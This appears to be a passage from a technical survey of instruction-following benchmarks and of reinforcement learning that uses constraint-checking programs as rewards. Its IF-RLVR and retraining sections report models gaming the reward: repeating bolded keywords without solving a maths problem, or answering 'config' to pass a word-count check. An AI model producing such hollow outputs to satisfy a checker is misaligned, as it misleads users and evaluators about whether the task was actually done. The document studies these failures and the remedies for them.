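Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular constraints without gaining a skill that carries over to others. They point out that IFBench uses the same task and scoring as IFEval and changes only the constraints. They explain that the overfitting could have come from training data, since developers often generate data aimed at improving how well models follow constraints. The team behind Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, for example, reported combining synthetic instructions with IFEval's own constraint types.

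### Overfitting or harder constraints

A model that had never seen either benchmark might also score lower on IFBench, because its constraints are harder. The team deliberately included challenging ones, such as writing only in words of two, three, five, seven or eleven letters, which is much harder than writing without commas. The fall in scores therefore combines the effect of difficulty with any effect of overfitting.

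The paper's figures show that difficulty strongly affects scores. An earlier version of Tulu 3 met 45% of the count constraints, 35% of the format constraints, 13% of the sentence constraints and 7% of the words constraints. If all were equally new to the model, novelty can't explain the 38-point range. The number of constraints per prompt doesn't explain the low scores either, since IFBench has at most two and IFEval has up to three.

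Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations. If people also scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval, the gap would show how much harder IFBench is. The gap for a model trained on neither set of constraints would serve the same purpose, and a larger gap for another model would suggest overfitting. The most direct test would use new constraints that are no harder than IFEval's. For example, a model that can avoid commas but not exclamation marks has learned something very narrow. Ai2 included a constraint against exclamation marks among the 29 it released for training, but the paper does not report how well existing models followed it.

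Tulu 3 led Qwen2.5 by almost eight points on IFEval but trailed it by about two on IFBench. This is weak evidence that IFBench is not just a harder test of the same skill, since Tulu 3 would then probably have kept some of its lead. But each IFBench score in this comparison has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so Tulu 3 could still be slightly ahead.

The training experiments in the same paper are better evidence of overfitting. Adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data raised scores on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench. Models trained on values outside IFEval's range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test used 1 to 20, also scored lower on IFEval than models trained on IFEval's own range. Training on a fixed set of constraints can produce gains that are partly tied to that set. Overfitting probably explains some of the difference between scores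 on the two benchmarks, but the paper doesn't establish how much. The experiments used a small open model, and they don't show how much of GPT-4.1's or Claude's IFEval score came from training on its constraints.

### Scores in 2026

Less than a year after its release, IFBench had become too easy to separate the best models. In June 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its overall intelligence index "due to saturation", but planned to keep testing new models on it. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* still listed xAI's Grok 4.3 as the leader with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

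Those three scores are effectively tied. Artificial Analysis runs each of 294 questions five times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The 0.4-point difference is about one question, while the standard error from the choice of questions is around two points. The original set had 300 questions, so comparisons with the launch scores are approximate, but the change in size is far too small to explain a rise from below 50% to 83%.

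The best models still fail about 49 of the 294 questions. Some of these failures may be checker errors, as in Vasileva's benchmark, and others may come from constraints that are still hard, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which are which.

The rise could reflect a general improvement in following constraints. Models that reason before answering can draft a response, count its words and correct it, which would help with almost any countable constraint, old or new. This would also fit o3's lead at launch.

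Developers may also have trained on similar constraints. IFBench's test data is public, as are Ai2's 29 training constraints and the programs that check them. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the training and test constraints as separate, but several are close relatives and one is the same in both lists:

| Constraint in the test | Constraint in the training set |
|---|---|
| Place a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
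| Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times | Use two keywords once and twice |
| Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters | Include a palindrome |
| Copy the words between two word positions | Copy the text between two character positions |
| Use no word more than a few times | Use no word more than once |

A model that learns to write one palindrome and can then write ten has generalised, but only slightly. A developer who uses Ai2's training set as intended could therefore improve on IFBench partly because some of the training constraints resemble the test constraints.

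Developers now build such training data themselves. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its reasoning model, says the company used reinforcement learning to train the model in instruction following, among other areas, and has an appendix on the types of constraints in the instruction-following data. Such training is a reasonable way to improve a model, but it weakens IFBench as a test of unfamiliar constraints. IFBench was informative in July 2025 because its constraints were new. To find out how much of the rise carries over, someone would have to test models on another set of constraints that developers have not seen.

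### What people ask for

IFBench covers only part of what users want, because every constraint needed a checker. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many real constraints have no easily verifiable answer, and that their own may seem "unnatural or contrived".

*WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) worked in the opposite direction, starting with requests that people typed into Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. The team took the first message of each conversation and removed coding tasks, toxic messages and languages other than English. A language model then estimated how likely each message was to contain constraints, and the team kept the top 10%. GPT-4o split each remaining request into its constraints. The resulting dataset has 7,523 tasks and 24,731 different constraints, or about three per task.

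Another model sorted the constraints into eight types. The two most common were instructions to include or avoid something and instructions to emphasise something. Most types are only partly within reach of a short program:

| Type | Example | Could a short program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Mention the puppy's black spots | Exact words, but not ideas |
| Focus or emphasis | Focus on the economic impact of a policy | No |
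| Style and tone | Keep the tone informal | Rarely |
| Persona and role | Act as a yoga coach | No |
| Quality | Make sure the answer is not biased | No |
| Format and structure | Present the data in a table | Often |
| Length | Use no more than 150 words | Yes, if the user gives a number |
| Editing | Change 75% of the words | Sometimes |

Lior and colleagues graded everything with a judge and did not count how many constraints code could check. Seven of their printed example tasks contain 20 constraints in total. A short program could check about seven of those, such as a 16-line limit for a poem, and could approximate a few more by searching for phrases like "black spots". The team chose these tasks to show variety, so the examples can't support a precise percentage, but content constraints appear often enough to suggest that programs with fixed rules would miss much of what people request.

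As with InFoBench's labels, a constraint's type does not determine whether code can check it. One user wanted 16 university courses arranged over four semesters, with every prerequisite in the right order. A program could check that timetable completely, but someone would have to write the program for that one request. A benchmark of reusable checkers leaves such requests out. Su and colleagues' verifier might handle them, because it has a language model write new programs for each request.

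Some real constraints resemble IFBench's odd ones. A prompt that Lior and colleagues used for filtering includes a request for vacation-rental headlines of four to six words, at least half of them alliterative. The IFBench constraint that each sentence have more alliteration than the last is stranger, but it requires a similar skill.

The sample has its own biases. People often visit Chatbot Arena to test models, and some of the most complicated requests were attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Removing the coding tasks also removed many requests whose results a program could have checked. Businesses that feed a model's output into other software may care far more about exact formats than these users did.

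Even so, models most often failed the constraints that programs are well suited to check. All 14 models struggled with length and, to a lesser extent, format, but they usually emphasised what the user wanted. Even strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B failed at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of tasks. The judge for these results was DeepSeek-V3, which the team had compared with GPT-4o but not with people. Judges often miscount, so some of the length failures may be wrong, and a lenient judge could have made emphasis look easy. But when the team read the tasks that most models had failed, they found mainly length constraints, especially exact ones such as a 300-word script.

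Programs may therefore catch many of the failures even if they can check only a minority of constraints. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, includes constraints on both format and meaning, because real requests often mix them and most earlier benchmarks tested only one kind.

IFEval ranks models in much the same order as WildIFEval, which includes constraints that IFEval leaves out, but this is weak evidence that IFEval measures what the users in WildIFEval wanted. Lior and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. WildIFEval's ranking had a tau of 0.90 with IFEval's, but 0.96 with that of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and almost any test would rank the largest above the smallest. Rankings based on persona constraints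 also agreed poorly with those based on most other types, including length, so the model that best keeps to word limits may not be the best at playing a persona.

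## IF-RLVR: reinforcement learning rewarded by programs

The programs that grade IFEval and IFBench can also supply the reward in training. *Tulu 3* described this use in November 2024 and reported small gains. In 2025 Pyatkin and colleagues developed it into a recipe called IF-RLVR, short for instruction-following RLVR. Their models scored much higher on both benchmarks but also learned to neglect the task.

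### Constraint checkers in Tulu 3

The Tulu 3 recipe has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of responses, making the better one in each pair more likely relative to the other. The last stage, RLVR, used 29,946 prompts. Half were maths problems, and the other half were instructions from an older training set, to which the team added constraints of IFEval's 25 types.

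A response earned 10 points if the program passed it and none otherwise. Training maximised that reward minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y)=v(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here *v* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model in training, π_θ, has moved from the starting model, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

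RLVR raised the 8B model's IFEval score from 81.1% to 82.4% and the 70B model's from 82.6% to 83.2%. The larger gain is about seven of IFEval's 541 prompts. The team chose the 8B checkpoint partly by its IFEval score, which makes the gain look slightly better than it would on fresh prompts. Some 8B runs reached 84.8% but did worse on other tests.

With a weak penalty (β = 0.01), the model satisfied the checkers with meaningless text. Signs of the problem also appeared at β = 0.1. When asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs, the model wrote little more than the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5". Another prompt required the letter "e" to appear 14 times. The model gave a length and added that the letter appears 14 times, but the response contains it 15 times.

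The gains hardly extended to other constraints. RLVR moved the 8B model from 23.9% to 24.3% on IFEval-OOD, a test of 52 new constraint types, many of which reappeared in IFBench. The same narrowness was clearer in the supervised stage. Leaving out a batch of synthetic data, part of which used IFEval's constraint types, lowered the IFEval score from 72.8% to 53.6%, while the IFEval-OOD score stayed about the same (17.6% with the data, 18.0% without).

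### The 2025 recipe

IF-RLVR uses more types of constraint and more constraints per prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues built and used the data as follows:

1. Take an instruction from Tulu 3's supervised training data.
2. Add between one and six constraints, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones.
3. Look up each combination in a table of conflicts, to avoid contradictions.
4. Have the model write 16 responses, run the checker for every constraint, and update the model with GRPO.

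One of the new constraints requires the response to start and end with the same word, and another requires square brackets around every word. The table of conflicts is necessary because some constraints can't be satisfied together, such as using a keyword five times and repeating no word. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and 2,000 training steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

The reward for a response to a prompt with *n* constraints is a sum:

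$$\text{reward}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i$$

Here *vᵢ* is the checker's result for constraint *i*, *mᵢ* is a multiplier, and *wᵢ* is a weight. The multiplier and weight let some constraints count more than others. If all constraints count equally, the reward is proportional to the number of constraints met.

The sum gives partial credit, which matters on hard prompts. Suppose four responses to a five-constraint prompt meet 4, 3, 3 and 2 of the constraints. An all-or-nothing reward would give every response 0, so GRPO would give the model no training signal. With the sum, the best response has an advantage of about +1.41 and the worst about −1.41, so the model can learn to meet more constraints before it has produced a response that meets all five.

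The sum does not depend on whether the response does the task. A few of the copying constraints tell the model to repeat the request without answering it, so a correct response to those prompts does not do the task.

### Gains on both benchmarks

The main experiment started from Tulu 3's 8B model after the DPO stage. The figures below come from the paper's comparison of models on six benchmarks.

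| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Maths (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| Finished Tulu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO and IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different numbers. It uses the finished Tulu 3 as the baseline and puts the final IFBench score at 45.9.

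The model's score rose by 11 points on IFEval and by 19 on IFBench, although IFBench's constraints were nominally new to it. Some of them were similar to constraints it had trained on, as the overlap between Ai2's training and test lists shows. The pass rate rose most on constraints about words, such as using each word no more than a few times, from 7% to 48%. It rose from 35% to 64% on format constraints, from 13% to 37% on sentence constraints, and only from 45% to 53% on counting constraints.

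### Which gains carry over to new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues varied one part of the training recipe at a time. Training on several constraints per prompt worked better than training on one. The best IFEval results came from training with up to five or six constraints per prompt, although IFEval never has more than three, so training on harder combinations helped with easier ones.

Extra training on IFEval's own constraint types mainly improved scores on IFEval. Training only on numbers outside the test's range helped less, but a model trained on a wider range that included the test's values did as well as one trained on exactly those values, and often better. Developers can therefore vary the numbers widely without hurting performance.

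In another experiment, the team left one category of IFEval's constraints out of training at a time. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or format hardly mattered, and the score stayed near 90%. But the model had less to learn about format and letter case, since before training it already met 94% of format constraints and 83% of letter-case constraints, compared with 79% for keywords and 69% for length. The small effect of omitting those two categories is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that skill with them transfers from other constraints.

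The team also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts. To make preference pairs, they collected responses from five other models and paired one that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. These scores are strict:

| Starting model and method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training, then DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| After supervised training, then GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
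| After DPO, then more DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| After DPO, then GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO's lead of nine or ten points on IFEval is convincing evidence that it teaches the practised constraints better. The evidence that it also generalises better is weak. Its leads on IFBench are 3.4 and 1.3 points, and each score has a standard error of about 2.6, so chance could account for them.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *IFDECORATOR*. Reinforcement learning raised the model's IFEval score from 72.6% to 83.7%, while DPO and two other methods that learn from selected responses left it unchanged or slightly lower, even with 64 sampled responses per instruction. Many instructions produced no usable training data for these methods. DPO needs both a successful and a failed response to the same instruction, and only about a fifth of the instructions produced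 both.

Models trained with IF-RLVR scored highest on new constraints when training started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as a chatbot.

| Starting model | IFEval after IF-RLVR | IFBench after IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 88.2 | 54.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO (built on Llama 3.1 8B) | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 87.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.1 | 45.9 |
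| OLMo 2, base | 70.4 | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 74.5 | 44.6 |

The base models were also prompted to reason before answering, and could use about 10,000 tokens instead of 2,000. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the better generalisation to the reasoning. This is plausible, but the comparison changes two things at once. The trained Qwen base model also did poorly at chat and maths, winning 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and solving 15% of the maths problems.

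Changing the mix of training data was a simpler way to raise some of the lower IFBench scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on single requests rose from 45.9% to 54.8% when the training data combined single requests with conversations in which the constraint comes in a later turn.

Rewarding one format can also make a model worse at another. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) examines models that RLVR has trained to mark their final answers in one way. When a later prompt asked for the answer after four hash signs, some of these models complied substantially less often than before training, while others showed no decline. A model could still get the answer right but put it where the user's software would not detect it.

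### What the model stopped doing

IF-RLVR most clearly hurt the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In this benchmark, a judge compares responses to ordinary user requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is corrected for length. Scores on maths, knowledge and reasoning changed by about two points at most, so the model had not lost much of what it knew, but it had become worse at writing answers that the judge preferred.

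Pyatkin and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 to rate the responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. They removed the constraint from the prompt they showed GPT-4.1, so it rated only how well each response did the task. The starting model's responses scored higher than the trained model's on both benchmarks.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model, because obeying such constraints unavoidably lowers quality. If a user wants a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, even the best summary will read oddly to a judge who doesn't know about the constraint. The same is true of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice, another of the paper's examples.

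In the paper's example of over-optimization, however, the task and the constraints do not conflict. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more for every 1-yuan price cut. The user asks which price cut gives the most profit. The response must have at least 972 words, use "interview" five times, include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight six sections. The trained model wrote those five words in bold over and over and never attempted the problem.

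A price cut of *x* yuan gives a daily profit of (40 − *x*)(20 + 25*x*) yuan, which peaks at 10,404 yuan when *x* = 19.6. With some padding, a response could have included that solution and still met every constraint, but including it would not have raised the reward. This is reward hacking without a checker error, because the response did contain the required words.

### Adding a preference model's score

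As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added the score of a preference model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response. The final reward *F* depends on the checkers' reward *V*, the preference score *S* and a threshold α:

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>\alpha\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le\alpha\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

They set α to 7, roughly the preference model's average score. With a single constraint worth one point, a response that meets it earns 2 if it is well written and 0.5 if it is not. A response that fails every constraint earns 0, however well written it is.

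Good writing can make up for a missed constraint. With two constraints, a good response that meets one gets a reward of 2, while a poor response that meets both gets 1.5. Better writing therefore raises the reward more than meeting the second constraint does, which may be one reason the scores for following constraints fell.

After 1,100 training steps with the mixed reward, the model scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. The mixed reward avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but it kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The finished Tulu 3 scored 82.4, 28.9 and 34.5, so the new model was better on IFEval, about equal on IFBench and somewhat worse on AlpacaEval 2. Pyatkin and colleagues call the combination a good balance, but it lost most of the improvement on new constraints that made IF-RLVR impressive.

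*Tulu 3* advised against adding preference scores to a checker's reward because they made results noisier. It based that advice on maths experiments, where the final answer is most of what the user wants and a program can compare it with a stored one. A word-count checker covers much less of the request, leaving more for a second signal to assess.

Preference training can also work against constraint following. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trains models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in a series of reinforcement learning stages, reports that a stage rewarded only by a preference model improved nearly every benchmark except IFEval. The paper attributes this to the qualities people prefer, which can conflict with strict constraints, and to training prompts that resembled IFEval's. The recipe puts constraint training after the preference stage.

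### IFDecorator: a check on intent

In IFDecorator, Guo and colleagues replaced the general quality score with IntentCheck, a judge that identifies what the user wanted and decides, yes or no, whether the response provides it. The reward is 1 only if the response passes IntentCheck and every other check, including both programs and judged criteria. A bolded list of keywords would earn nothing for the flower-shop problem, even if it contained every keyword. Unlike the mixed reward, this one doesn't let good writing make up for a missed constraint.

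The team also controlled the difficulty of the prompts. One model added constraints to an instruction and another tried to follow it. If nearly every attempt passed, the first model added more constraints. If almost none did, the first model started again. This left only 3,625 training prompts. Turning off the filter for overly hard prompts lowered the 7B model's IFEval score by 4.6 points.

To measure hacking, Guo and colleagues wrote "trip wires", prompts that invite a known shortcut. For example, a prompt asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in brackets as an illustration. A program checks whether the response merely copies the illustration. Other shortcut patterns include dummy list entries and one letter repeated to reach a required count. The hack rate is the share of these prompts on which the response matches at least one pattern. The trip wires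 never affect the reward, so training does not teach the model to avoid them.

With programs alone as the reward, the hack rate peaked at 65.7%. The paper reports that IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A 7B judge worked nearly as well as a 32B one. A training run without IntentCheck scored higher on IFEval (90.0%) than the 7B model trained with the full method (83.7%), but its score is less trustworthy because its hack rate was high.

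The full method also improved a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 79.5% to 87.4% on IFEval and from 62.6% to 66.8% on FollowBench, without changing its average on 12 general benchmarks. The FollowBench gain suggests some benefit beyond program-checked constraints, although training also used judged criteria. The hack rate is less complete evidence because it counts only shortcuts someone had already thought of. For example, a one-word answer to a request for an explanation might match none of the patterns.

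### Retraining in 2026

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, from October 2026, gives the most detailed measurements of the damage. The researchers retrained Tulu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning, on 95,373 prompts that Ai2 had released. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each response answered the request, from 1 to 10. The last row shows CALIF, the paper's remedy.

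| Average over five setups | IFBench | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| After IF-RLVR | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| After CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

The researchers also separated prompts by outcome, which helps answer the objection that obeying an odd constraint must lower quality. On prompts where the model failed the constraint before IF-RLVR and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points, and obeying the constraint could explain part of that drop. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both times. The constraint can't explain this loss, because the model had already met it with a better response before IF-RLVR.

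One of those prompts asks the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model answered in three sentences and passed. Afterwards, its whole response was the word "config", which also passed. The smallest model's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. The damage was worst on word constraints, where the pass rate had also risen most, which suggests that some of IF-RLVR's largest gains came from shorter responses.

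IF-RLVR did not reliably help on requirements that a judge grades. The researchers tested five setups on three benchmarks of this kind, and IF-RLVR improved only 14 of the 45 scores (nine per setup). Tulu 3 8B fell from 65.3% to 58.9% on FollowBench's all-or-nothing score. On ComplexBench, it gained four points on format but lost nine on whether the answer was useful and factual. But Qwen3-4B, the largest reasoning setup, improved slightly on all three FollowBench scores.

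### Larger models

Evidence from larger models is less controlled but supports the same conclusion. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Russian-language model built on Qwen3-32B for more than 200 applications within a company. When only the constraint checks set the reward, the model learned to write minimal, empty responses that passed the checks.

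Their remedy resembles the mixed reward but uses a different threshold for each prompt, because a fixed threshold is too easy for some prompts and too hard for others. A response that passes the checks loses part of its reward if a preference model rates it below the average score of a stronger model's responses to the same prompt. With this penalty, the score on a Russian version of IFEval rose from 78.7% to 82.7%. The score on one test of chat quality rose by 2.4 points, but the score on another, based on the company's own requests, fell by 1.7.

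Tsymboi and colleagues also tried training one model on several rewards at once. Training an 8B model with rewards for satisfying constraints and using tools correctly raised its Russian IFEval score from 73.1% to 80.1%, but lowered its score on a tool-use test from 61.2% to 54.5%. They therefore trained separate models and merged their weights. Adding another reward to balance the checker may not work if the rewards interfere.

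*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* compares three pairs of Ai2's released OLMo 3 models, before and after an RLVR stage that included constraint checking. In every pair, the later model met more constraints but gave worse answers. Frontier models with higher IFBench scores also tended to give worse answers. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one prompt with a full explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the same prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and was rated 2.00.

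Reward hacking would explain these results, but the results don't prove it, because the OLMo 3 stage included other tasks and companies' models differ in many ways besides constraint training. The controlled retraining of smaller models makes the explanation more credible.

### Penalties and likelihood

A stronger KL penalty can prevent the hacking by keeping the model close to the starting model, which would not have answered "config", but it can also prevent nearly all of the learning. The 2026 retraining study tried a range of penalties on Qwen3-1.7B. At β = 0.05, the quality of its answers returned to the original 3.98, but its IFBench score rose only from 22.2% before training to 23.0%. In tests by Guo and colleagues, hacking remained high even with a penalty.

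CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, comes from an application of Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, a constraint *c* and a response *y*,

$$p(y\mid x,c)\propto p(c\mid y,x)\;p(y\mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that the response meets the constraint, which a checker can decide. The second is the probability of the response given the request without the constraint. IF-RLVR rewards only the first. The second can be estimated from the probabilities the starting model assigns to the words of the response, without a judge or a preference model.

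Rewarding that likelihood directly failed, because repetitive text is very predictable. Qwen3-1.7B's average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and quality fell to 1.91, lower than with IF-RLVR. CALIF therefore rewards a range of likelihoods. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it. The likelihoods of these answers, both calculated without the constraint, normally set the bottom and top of the range. A response that meets at least one constraint gets a bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood falls within the range. Below the range, it keeps the checker's reward without the bonus, and above the range, the reward is zero.

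Even a small bonus can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If four responses all meet the constraint and only one gets the bonus, their rewards are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1. The advantages are then +1.73 for the response with the bonus and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if one response had passed and three had failed.

CALIF kept answer quality at its original level and improved 40 of the 45 scores on judge-graded benchmarks. It kept about 43% of IF-RLVR's gain on IFBench. One weakness is that likelihood does not measure truth, so a fluent wrong answer can earn the bonus. Another is that an excellent response might fall below the range if the constraint requires text that would otherwise be very unlikely, such as words in alphabetical order.

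For Tulu 3 8B, CALIF reached 29.8% on IFBench, close to the 30% that Pyatkin and colleagues got with a preference model. Both are far below the 44.6% from checkers alone. The real loss is smaller than that gap, because IFBench also gives full credit to responses like "config".

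## VerIF: programs and a judge in one reward

Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference model's score to counter IF-RLVR's neglect of the task. A month before their paper appeared, *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a different combination, in which programs check the constraints they can and a judge grades the rest.

### One reward from two verdicts

VerIF sorts the constraints in an instruction into hard ones (length, format and keywords) and soft ones (everything else, such as style). Programs check the hard constraints. QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, judges the soft ones. For an instruction *x* and a response *y*, the reward is

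$$\text{VerIF}(x,y)=F\big(\text{Code}(y,C_h),\ \text{LLM}(y,C_s)\big)$$

*Code* is 1 if the response meets every hard constraint in the set *C_h*, and 0 otherwise. *LLM* is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets every soft constraint in *C_s*, and 0 otherwise. *F* combines the two numbers. Peng and colleagues mention multiplying them but averaged them in their experiments, so a response earns 0, 0.5 or 1.

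Suppose a shop wants a rucksack description that is at most 80 words long, includes the word "waterproof", has a playful tone and suits first-time hikers. One response meets all four constraints and earns 1. A second is playful and suits first-time hikers but runs to 95 words, and a third is short and includes "waterproof" but is dull. Each earns 0.5. A fourth is both too long and dull and earns 0. Under GRPO the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the two scores were multiplied instead, the second and third responses would also score 0, and training would discourage them as strongly as the fourth. Without the first response, every response in the group would then score 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

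*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends setting the judge's reward to zero whenever the program's check fails, instead of averaging the two, so that partial credit from the judge can't reinforce a fatal error. But that advice concerns generated code, where a structural error can make the output useless, whereas a rucksack description that is 15 words too long is still mostly what the shop wanted.

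The VerIF reward has no separate term for doing the task, so a reply containing only the word "waterproof" would still earn 0.5. It would rarely earn 1, though, because a response can hardly be playful and suited to new hikers without describing the rucksack.

Peng and colleagues tested this division of labour before any training, on pairs of responses in which one followed the instruction better. (The test set is called IFBench but is unrelated to Ai2's benchmark of the same name.) When the worse response broke only hard constraints, programs picked the better one 60.6% of the time and QwQ 31.5%. The figures were 13.2% and 48.1% when it broke only soft constraints. Some of these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because yes-or-no verdicts often tie and ties counted as failures. Together, programs and QwQ picked the better response in 58.1% of all pairs.

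### Constraints taken from existing answers

The training set, VerInstruct, has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. The team built it as follows:

1. Sample 25,000 instructions with their responses from four public datasets.
2. Have Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read each response and write constraints that it already satisfies, such as its tone. The team calls this back-translation.
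3. Set the length constraints with a script that measures the response, because language models handle length badly.
4. Have Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a Python program for each hard constraint, and mark each soft constraint for the judge.
5. Drop instructions with fewer than two constraints.

Working backwards from an answer avoids most of the absurd combinations that IFEval's developers had to filter out, since at least one response satisfies all the constraints. The team checked the programs by hand and found almost no errors. The prompt for writing the programs contains simple examples, one of which would count "hugely" as "huge", as IFEval's keyword counter would.

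The paper classifies format constraints inconsistently. The main text lists them as hard, but the appendix counts them as soft because a program can't easily verify requirements such as a hierarchical structure. By the appendix's count, 77.7% of the constraints are soft. An average instruction has about 1.4 hard constraints and 4.8 soft ones, and each group determines half the reward. Breaking a word limit can therefore lower the reward as much as breaking every constraint on content, style and format.

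### Results on both kinds of benchmark

Peng and colleagues trained two models with GRPO. One was Tulu 3 8B after its supervised stage. The finished Tulu 3 is a useful comparison because it started from the same model and then went through DPO and RLVR.

| Benchmark | Graded by | Before | After VerIF | Finished Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | Programs | 68.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 |
| Multi-IF (IFEval in longer, multilingual conversations), third turn | Programs | 40.3 | 54.0 | 51.2 |
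| SysBench (system prompts) | Judge | 33.2 | 54.7 | 48.9 |
| FollowBench, per constraint | Programs and judge | 62.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| CFBench, all-or-nothing | Judge | 63 | 72 | 72 |

VerIF improved every score, including those for conversations and system prompts, although VerInstruct contains only single requests in English. The model outperforms the finished Tulu 3 on IFEval and SysBench but not on FollowBench or CFBench, although the paper concludes that it outperforms Tulu 3 overall. The IFEval score is slightly inflated because the team used IFEval to choose the checkpoint. The best checkpoint usually came within 200 steps, before the model had seen a third of the data.

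The second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already reasoned before answering. It gained about 16 points on IFEval, 7 on FollowBench and 2 on CFBench.

VerIF raised Tulu 3's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0, and maths scores rose too. IF-RLVR had lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 21.3, but it started after DPO, so the two methods ended with similar scores. The experiment doesn't show whether VerIF would preserve the quality of a model that already writes well. The reasoning model's score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

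### Removing one signal at a time

The team then retrained the Tulu model with parts of the reward missing or replaced.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Programs for hard constraints, QwQ for soft (VerIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ for soft constraints, hard ones ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
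| Programs for hard constraints, soft ones ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Programs for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Judged constraints improved only when the reward included a judge. Without one, the CFBench score fell four points below its starting value, which is about the largest drop that chance could produce on 1,000 prompts. The 13-point gap between this model and the one trained with VerIF is far too large to be due to chance.

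Adding the programs to the judge for soft constraints raised the IFEval score by 8.3 points but made almost no difference on CFBench, the judged benchmark. The model trained on soft constraints alone scored 73 on CFBench, one point above VerIF, which contradicts the paper's statement that removing any component makes the model worse.

Training with programs alone produced an IFEval score 1.5 points lower than training with a judge that ignored hard constraints, which is odd but could be chance. Pyatkin and colleagues reached 85.8% on IFEval with programs alone, also starting after supervised training. Their data was full of IFEval's own constraint types, while VerInstruct has fewer than two hard constraints per instruction. The ablation therefore measures how much the model could learn from VerInstruct's few hard constraints, not how much a model can learn from programs in general.

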